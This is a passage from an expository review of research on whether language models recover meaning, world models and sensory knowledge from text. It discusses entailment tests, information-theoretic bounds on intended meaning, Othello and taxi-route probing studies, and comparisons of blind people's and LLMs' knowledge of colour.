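Here "end" means that the speaker stops. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If the two sides are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. The authors later added that the test can also give a false positive when y almost contradicts x.

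Counting sentences in a corpus is not a practical way to apply the test. Merrill and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences to test four-word sentences, which is about the size of GPT-3's training data, and 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also needs the probability that someone says exactly the same thing twice in a row, and training is unlikely to make that estimate accurate.

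Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had already labelled for entailment. The test distinguished the pairs well above chance, but mostly in the wrong direction. In theory, someone who has said "I have two cats" should be unlikely to add "I have a cat", but the models usually gave entailed sentences a higher probability than others. The reversed test worked better in models that were better at predicting text, but the original direction worked better than the reversed one for sentences that depended on "and" and "or".

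The reason seems to be that people repeat themselves much more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues found that 0.24 to 1.88 per cent of the sentences they checked, depending on the source, followed from the five before them. They would have expected at most about 0.005 per cent if speakers avoided redundancy. Of the sentences that followed from earlier ones, about 44 per cent were repetitions and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer complains at length about watery oysters and then adds that he or she was fairly disappointed in them.

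This is decent evidence that text contains information about entailment and that models learn some of it. Part of the effect may arise simply because a sentence that follows from another often repeats some of its words. The reversal also shows that the proof is incomplete as an account of learning. An ideal learner can infer entailment from the probabilities only if it knows how speakers choose what to say. The researchers found the right direction by checking against labelled pairs, which a learner with only text would not have.

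Entailments, like the oracle's answers, don't fix what words refer to. Putnam's reinterpretation of "cat" and "mat" leaves every sentence true in the same circumstances as before, so it also preserves every entailment.

### What only context can settle

Communicative intent depends on the situation much more than standing meaning does. A builder who shouts "Slab!" usually wants someone to bring one, although the word means only a slab. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) ask in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* how often anyone could recover the intended meaning from the words alone.

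They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, the uncertainty that remains about the meaning after hearing the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for a listener who knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people usually understand each other. I(M; C | U) is how much the context reduces the uncertainty left by the utterance. When someone calls "Slab!" on a building site, the context resolves almost all of that uncertainty.

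If there are |M| possible meanings and p is the probability of identifying the right one from the utterance, then:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

The term H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The bound follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. This bound applies to any system, however much text it has trained on, because processing an utterance cannot add information about what the speaker meant.

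With nine possible meanings and 2 bits of remaining uncertainty, log₂(9 − 1) is 3, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.646. But the actual chance of success can be much lower, because 2 bits of uncertainty can take different forms:

| Probabilities of the nine meanings | Uncertainty | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| One at 64.6%, the other eight at 4.4% each | 2 bits | 64.6% |
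| Four at 25% each, the other five at zero | 2 bits | 25% |

The bound is therefore only an upper limit. A model that stays below it may not have extracted everything the words contain, and a model can exceed a correctly calculated bound only by chance in a small sample. The more interesting question is how close real models come to it.

### Missing pronouns and coloured chips

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear. After dinner, someone may ask a friend the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" without the word for "you". Cheng and Cotterell took television subtitles from Wang, Tu and colleagues' *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models* (2018) and kept 904,996 short utterances with exactly one pronoun, whether spoken or dropped. They gave these utterances, one at a time, to six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had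 also been trained on images. They then trained small decoders to predict the intended pronoun from the models' internal states.

About 80 per cent of the utterances contain the pronoun, so the task is mostly easy. A rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of the time when the pronoun is missing. No model did considerably better than this rule. Every model also stayed below the theoretical ceiling, which Cheng and Cotterell give as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

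Cheng and Cotterell conclude that the utterances themselves contain little information about the missing pronoun. This may be right, but the models or the decoders could also have missed some of it, especially as the decoders were trained on a subsample of only 50,000 utterances. The ceiling of 0.94 is also uncertain, because they appear to have calculated it from 13 possible forms (the twelve pronouns and no pronoun) and not from whole sentences. Someone who reads the whole sentence might exceed it, since the other words can contain clues. For example, a question about having chewing gum is more likely to concern "you" than "I". Giving Mandarin speakers the same utterances without the programme would show how much a good reader can infer.

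The other experiment uses a game from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017). Two people see the same three coloured chips, and one describes a target chip so that the other can click on it. Speakers may name the same chip differently depending on the other two. A speaker may call the target "blue" even when another chip is also a shade of blue, if the target is the more typical one. Speakers used comparatives such as "darker" in 1.7 per cent of messages when all three colours were far apart, but in 14.2 per cent when one other chip was close in colour to the target. Listeners chose correctly 97 per cent of the time when the colours were far apart and 83 per cent when all three were similar.

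Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 successful rounds and had their models predict the target colour from the message alone. This is harder than the listener's task, because the listener only had to choose among three visible chips. "Darker" helps someone who can see what the colour is darker than, but gives little information about the colour by itself. A guess counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target in a colour space where each dimension runs from 0 to 1. The ceiling was 0.70, and again no model exceeded it.

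The ceiling for colours is only an estimate. Cheng and Cotterell apply the bound by dividing the colour space into cells and reasoning that a guess close enough to the true colour must fall in the right cell. This reasoning fails near the borders between cells. Suppose the true value is between 0.05 and 0.45 on a scale, and two cells meet at 0.25. A guess of 0.25 is always within 0.2 of the true value, but the true value could be in either cell. A limit on how often the right cell can be found therefore does not always limit how often a guess can be close.

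### One sentence or a whole conversation

The bound does not depend on how a system learned the language. A fluent Mandarin speaker who sees only "Have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper faces the same bound as a language model, and nobody would conclude that the speaker doesn't understand Mandarin. Similarly, scholars can translate the words of the Pylos tablet about the priestess's slaves but lack what the clerk knew. The bound therefore cannot be used to distinguish a reader who understands the language from one who has only learned its patterns.

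Cheng and Cotterell nevertheless conclude that systems trained on text without context learn "provably impoverished representations" of intended meaning, which goes further than the theorem. They count the earlier conversation as part of the context and leave it out of their experiments, but a language model usually reads much more than one sentence. If the previous line is "My breath smells of garlic", it is fairly clear who is supposed to have the chewing gum. If U in the same equation is the whole conversation, the context includes only what lies outside the text, and there is often less ambiguity left to resolve. Text also describes situations, as when a novel tells readers who is speaking to whom and how the other person responds, so a model could learn how context affects meaning even though many individual sentences appear without any.

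Whether models use the surrounding text well is a separate question. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) tested models on longer Chinese documents, such as news reports and telephone conversations, with 3,607 dropped pronouns in all. When they marked where a pronoun had been dropped and asked what it referred to, the models were right only 25 to 32 per cent of the time. In a sample of English translations, the models rendered 35 to 44 per cent of the dropped pronouns correctly.

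Some of these gaps can't be filled from the text. When a speaker drops the pronoun from "I am leaving", the missing word refers to the speaker, who may never be identified in the document. But the information bound can't explain most of the translation failures. Two native speakers judged the translations from the surrounding text and agreed fairly well on which were correct, so the models missed information that people could find in the same text. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025, including small versions of OpenAI's models and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, so newer models may do better.

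## Does a system that predicts data well recover the process that produced the data?

Text only partly describes the situations people talk about, so it is hard to say how much of those situations a model could have recovered. Other data come from simpler processes, such as a board game or trips through a city's streets. Researchers know these processes exactly, so they can check what a model has learned about them.

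Perfect prediction doesn't always require a model of the process. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program for noughts and crosses that looks up each sequence of moves in a table to find the resulting board. The program never makes a mistake, but they think it is unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. For longer games the table would be impossibly large, so a system needs a more compact method. It could track the hidden state, which consists of facts that aren't stated in the data but determine what can happen next, such as the position of each piece, or it could rely on shortcuts, which are local rules that usually work.

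A program can predict legal moves very well by using a crude shortcut. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They also prove that a system that gets the set of legal next moves exactly right in every position will produce all the legal games and no others. But a system that is nearly always right about the next move can still be very far from producing exactly the legal games.

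### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves records where each disc was placed but not its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a string of symbols, one for each square played. Nobody told the network the rules or which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still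 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the board. They trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, or roughly one per board. Similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. This comparison is important because even an untrained network's activations preserve some information about the moves, and a probe can learn to compute part of the board state from that information itself.

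A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, notes that the rest of the network may be unable to decode what an outside probe can. An intervention tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the predictions change accordingly. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different answer for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorised which moves went with them.

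Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes did badly because they were trained to detect black and white discs. The network instead encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the label for the same disc switches with every move. Simple probes work well with these labels, and simple additions to the activations can control the predicted moves. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid task whose rules constrain groups of cells. The network encoded the groups, whereas earlier studies had found one feature per cell.

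The Othello network has only 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). But in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board's layout, with very similar features.

The network uses many local rules to compute an accurate encoding of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one such rule, followed by a unit that Lin and colleagues discovered in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only these squares, and other units have to correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is. A person would apply one general procedure to the whole board, updating it after every move. The network can't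 replay a sixty-move game this way because its eight layers allow only eight sequential steps. It seems to have both a model of the hidden state and a collection of shortcuts.

### Models trained on programs

Bender and Koller thought it ridiculous to ask a model to execute programs if it had seen only code. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a related question by training a model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text gave five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. Given new examples, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time. As the model wrote, a probe could recover the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it, with a combined accuracy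 of 82 per cent.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations contained only a record of the commands, which the probe had learned to execute. They trained new probes to recover the states that would have resulted if the commands had meant something else. If the activations contained only a record, the new probes should have been about as accurate as the original, but they were less accurate. This is good evidence that the model itself computed the intermediate states. It isn't a counterexample to Bender and Koller, though, because the training text included inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller's test ruled out.

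Results for larger models and ordinary code are mixed. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, found that code models encode data types, such as whether a value is a number or text, even when the code doesn't state them. The encodings were similar enough across Java and Python that a probe trained on one language worked on the other. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found representations of programs in models that work as coding agents, but it also cites earlier research in which code models captured syntax well but little about whether two programs compute the same thing.

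*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a clearer failure. Probes on the activations of four code models recovered the final value of a variable no better than picking at random from the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31 per cent of the time. The models themselves were right 70 to 75 per cent of the time, so they must have got the answer somehow, and the probes may have missed how.

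### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on probes. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions, such as "north, north-east, east". They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

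All three models scored highly on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The first model found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated different routes to the same intersection alike. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same possible continuations, however they got there, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. They scored how often the models did so, from 0 to 1. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

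| Training routes | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, they tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even for the random-walk model, the best of the three, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few errors in the routes could explain this, they added errors at the model's rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

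Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and a probe predicted where a legal turn would lead 89 per cent of the time, even at intersections it hadn't trained on. They also tried to change the taxi's represented location by subtracting the code for its current intersection and adding the code for one next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then output the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. Adding the code for a random intersection worked only 8 per cent of the time.

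Beckmann and colleagues think that the model has learned a good map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. The codes for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a fairly small number of dimensions. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the model may choose a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. In 94 of the pairs of routes they inspected, the model did not accept the same continuations after both routes, although its activations identified the correct intersection after each. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the same-place score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is still well below 1, so errors in tracking position may not fully explain the model's failures.

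This reply doesn't work for the other two models. In the model that found the shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections with the same accuracy. The model did encode the direction of the destination, and changing that encoding changed its route. It had apparently learned to head the right way and make familiar turns, which is enough to find shortest routes until a detour leads somewhere unfamiliar. The amount of data probably doesn't fully explain this, because the second model had about ten times as many routes and did no better. Random walks also include turns that nobody looking for the shortest route would take, so they contain more information about how the streets connect.

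The same dependence on training data appears in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the tests of Vafa and colleagues, while one trained on championship games usually treated openings differently even when they led to the same board. GPT-4 failed a similar test in 2024. It solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting, but scored only 0.21 for treating two sets of clues as equivalent when they allowed the same seating arrangements.

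### Planets without Newton

The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also recover Newton's law. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

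They reasoned that a system's model of the world should show in how it generalises from a few examples, as a physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out a great deal from a few measurements. They therefore trained the network further, on a small number of true forces, and had it predict the rest. Newton's law says that the force between a sun and a planet depends on their masses and the distance between them:

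F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The program did find Newton's law for all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

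A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also gave three leading language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The models may still have been able to apply Newton's law when asked to, and newer models may be better at recognising it.

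Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force. Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate.

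They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With a hundred, simple probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force was almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse worse. Two positions a short time Δt apart are enough if the network can work out the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass:

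r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Their task was easier than the original because every orbit had the same central mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The result still shows that the same kind of network can learn either description.

The network with a hundred positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. So the better predictor had learned Kepler's description rather than Newton's. Kepler's description is more than a collection of shortcuts, since the orbits really are ellipses, but it doesn't explain why they are. Liu and colleagues suspect that Newton's description would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, although they didn't test this. If a passing star disturbed a planet, for example, the old ellipse would no longer predict its path, but the law of force would still apply.

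### Whether the recovered state is about anything

Even if a network encoded the Othello board perfectly and used that encoding for every prediction, the question of reference would remain open. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, so with random play there are four equally good ways to match the network's symbols to the squares of a real board. The researchers chose one of them when they labelled the boards for the probe. Interventions don't settle which match is right, because they only show that changing one part of the network's pattern changes another part, the predicted moves.

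For a game, this may not matter much. People can play Othello with discs, coins or marks on a screen, and anything that follows the right pattern of moves is a game of Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly takes the network's subject to be how positions change under the rules, not any particular board.

If a city's drains connected in the same pattern as Manhattan's streets, directions for a robot crawling through them could produce exactly the same training data, and so the same network. Williams (2025), in *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a matching structure alone isn't enough to make a model's inner states about something in the world, but that it could be enough if it plays the right role in how the model works. Beckmann and colleagues think the random-walk model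 meets conditions of this kind, because its map matches the streets and it uses the map to choose turns. But the network trained on the drains would use its map in the same way. If one network is about streets and the other about drains, the difference must come from something outside them, such as where their training routes came from.

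## What can be learned about colour and other sensed qualities from words alone?

The philosopher John Locke thought that nobody could learn what a colour word means from other words. *Aligning sensations*, an article about links between the senses, quotes his 1690 example of a studious blind man who tries to understand light and colours from his books and friends. The man finally announces that he knows what "scarlet" means, and says it is like the sound of a trumpet.

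People blind from birth regularly hear and read colour words but have never seen a colour. They have more sources of information than a text-only model, because they can touch, hear and smell things and ask other people about them. But Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that colour has no counterpart in touch or sound. What blind people know about it must therefore come largely from language.

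### Sorting animals by name

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants received cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile. They then correlated these counts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

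| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Sighted people grouped the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, and the pig with the flamingo, but the blind participants formed no such groups.

Blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape, even though sighted participants' descriptions of shape were long and inconsistent. Sighted participants could describe their colour piles in a word or two, and mostly chose the same words. This result is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey".

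Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not that they have red breasts. The participants' answers fit this explanation. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted ones said skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Blind people were also more likely to say that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

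### How often does anyone mention that elephants are grey?

The argument against learning from descriptions assumes that people often mention what is easy to describe. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) tested this assumption on 750 million words of film and television subtitles. When speakers gave one of the thirty animals a colour, it was the typical one only 25 per cent of the time. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". Speakers leave out what their listeners already know, so a blind person who learned entirely from descriptions would also do badly on colour. Ostarek and colleagues added that people first have to learn which animals are birds, and probably do so through language.

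*Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, 2019) looked for visual information in word embeddings. The study measured, for instance, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The embeddings partly predicted how both blind and sighted people judged shape, texture and colour, although they held much less information about colour than about shape. The embeddings also reflected which animals are related. For words such as "twinkle" and "sparkle", the embeddings' similarities correlated at 0.59 with sighted people's judgments and 0.63 with blind people's, but the two groups' judgments correlated at 0.90 with each other.

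In their *Reply to Lewis et al.* (2019), Kim and colleagues agreed that language is a key source but doubted that people learn by tracking which words occur together. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the embeddings on every feature, and the embeddings led to errors that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. This is decent evidence that people do more than simple embeddings do, but weaker evidence about what text contains, because a better learner could extract more from the same text, including the fact that fish don't have feathers.

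### Black polar bears

Locke thought a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but suppose that "yellow" named a texture. He therefore expected blind people to know isolated facts about colour without understanding them. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), a study of 20 blind and 19 sighted people, found almost the opposite. According to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), only half the blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with practically all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

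The researchers also described an imaginary island with invented objects, such as green gems used for power and yellow devices for spraying odourless chemicals. Participants guessed whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again made similar distinctions between natural objects, manufactured objects whose colour serves a purpose, and those whose colour does not. When the researchers asked why things have their colours, about half of each group said objects like stop signs follow a convention, and a quarter said the colour makes them easier to see.

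Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears are black because black helps them absorb heat. The participant had apparently never heard, or had forgotten, that polar bears are white, but understood that dark surfaces absorb more heat and that an animal's colour can help it survive.

But people who know a fact about colour don't always use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) cites an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. For sighted people, colour is one of the things that make a lemon and a banana alike.

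### Models that have read about colour

Between 2021 and 2024, several teams reported that language models trained on text could name the usual colours of common objects and reproduce some of the similarities among colours. For example, the models placed red closer to orange than to green, according to a summary of this work by Hauptman and colleagues. This mattered because colour had seemed a clear case of something a text-only model couldn't learn about. But the finding concerned the relations among colours, which people express whenever they write that something is reddish-orange.

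Hauptman and colleagues then asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 how many colours each of sixty manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and bright colours were useful for only one object in each pair. Both groups and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for the objects that benefited from bright colours. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and a sighted person's at 0.72. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.50 with those of individuals in either group.

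The result for differences within pairs, such as how many more colours a fairy-tale book has than a manual, was less expected. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.60 with the blind group's but only at 0.23 with the sighted group's, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. One explanation is that blind people and the model had both learned from language, while sighted people also remembered particular books and manuals. With only thirty pairs, however, the comparison is not very precise.

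Participants also had to explain their answers. One blind participant said a manual would need a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation began "Most I've seen", although Hauptman and colleagues say it was trained only on text. If they are right, it had never seen a manual and was repeating the way sighted people talk, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

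### From feelings to smells to movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, covering about 4,442 words and eighteen features, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They used two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. They gave the same instructions to four models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and ran each model four times.

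Six of the features concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much one experiences a flower through actions of the torso. Seven concerned no particular sense or movement, and included how exciting a word is, how good or bad it is, and how easy it is to imagine.

The researchers first checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. They then compared the models' whole patterns of similarity with people's. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The last two columns of the table show how much lower the correlation between these patterns was than for the first group of features.

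| Features | Cases where a model agreed with people about as well as people did | Fall in pattern similarity, OpenAI | Fall in pattern similarity, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | – | – |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | about 0.02 | about 0.24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | about 0.21 | about 0.22 |

For OpenAI's models, agreement was almost as high on the senses as on the first group, but much lower on movement. For Google's models, it was much lower on both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between the two. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movements than about sensations, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

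Only GPT-4 matched people on any features of the senses and movement, and it did so on six. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. GPT-3.5 matched people on four of the first seven features and PaLM on two, but neither did on any of the other eleven. Their failure on those eleven is a strong result because the standard was not especially demanding. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives roughly the average opinion can agree with each person better than another person does, as the models did on some features.

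To estimate what training on images changes, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. If images help, the newer model in each pair should improve most on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings. In those ratings, the correlation with vision is 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. How strongly a feature correlates with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across features, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's.

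The pattern is what one would expect if images helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so the effect of images is hard to isolate, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Something else seems to have mattered too, because in their results for taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Photographs of food may have helped a little, but more text or better training seems at least as likely an explanation.

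The comparison also raises a problem for the study of fairy-tale books and manuals. Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images as well as text, while Hauptman and colleagues call their version text-only. A version that accepts only text could still have learned from images during training, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM are safer evidence of what can be learned from text alone.

These models are old, but a more recent study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), also found a gap. It had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, a task on which people often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, while people's correlated with one another at above 0.9. Models did better when they rated the concepts directly. The study also found features related to sensation and internal states inside Google's Gemma models. So a model may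 hold more of this information than it uses when it answers freely, and a low score on one task doesn't show that text lacks it.

### Could red and green trade places?

Locke also wondered whether a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they might never discover the difference.

Whether they could discover it depends partly on whether the similarities among colours have a symmetry, as some of the railway maps did. The table gives two invented sets of similarities for four colours, on a scale from 0 to 10.

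| Pair | Even | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 5 | 6 |
| Yellow and green | 5 | 5 |
| Green and blue | 5 | 4 |
| Blue and red | 5 | 3 |
| Red and green | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow and blue | 1 | 1 |

Swapping red and green changes none of the numbers in the even version, but it does change some in the lopsided version. There, someone with the two colours swapped would say that yellow looks more like green than like red, and everyone else would say the reverse. No other rearrangement of the four colours keeps all the lopsided version's numbers the same either.

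Real colours are somewhat asymmetrical. Dark yellow looks brown or olive, while dark blue still looks blue. Pale red is pink, which seems like a different colour, while pale green still seems green. In the 1980s, the philosopher C. L. Hardin used irregularities like these to argue that a swap of colours would show up in what people say. The strength of the argument for red and green depends on whether the irregularities are large enough to notice and whether some more complicated rearrangement would preserve them.

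Language conveys some of this pattern. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that the colours form a circle, according to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts. If that circle were perfectly even, it could be turned or flipped without changing the relations between colours, so those relations alone would not show which part is red. But Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan note in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* that many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. Blind people have felt heat and weight, so these associations can help to fix which part of the circle is red.

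Even if the pattern of similarities among colours has no symmetries, it doesn't convey what red looks like. No colours could be swapped with one another without changing the pattern, but all of them could be replaced with something else. If someone composed a set of sounds with the same similarities as the colours, every statement about which colours are alike would also be true of the corresponding sounds. This is Newman's objection applied to experience. Locke's blind man may have been right that scarlet stands out among colours roughly as a trumpet does among instruments, but he still wouldn't have known how scarlet looks.

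Xie and Alanwar (2026) make a similar distinction for language models in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They compare a word to an index into a codebook that speakers share. They argue that text contains the indices and the relations among them, while the senses supply the content. This describes how red looks reasonably well, but it fits other parts of a word's content less well. For example, part of what people know about red is that red paint makes a stop sign easier to notice, and blind people learn this from conversation.

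### What Mary learns

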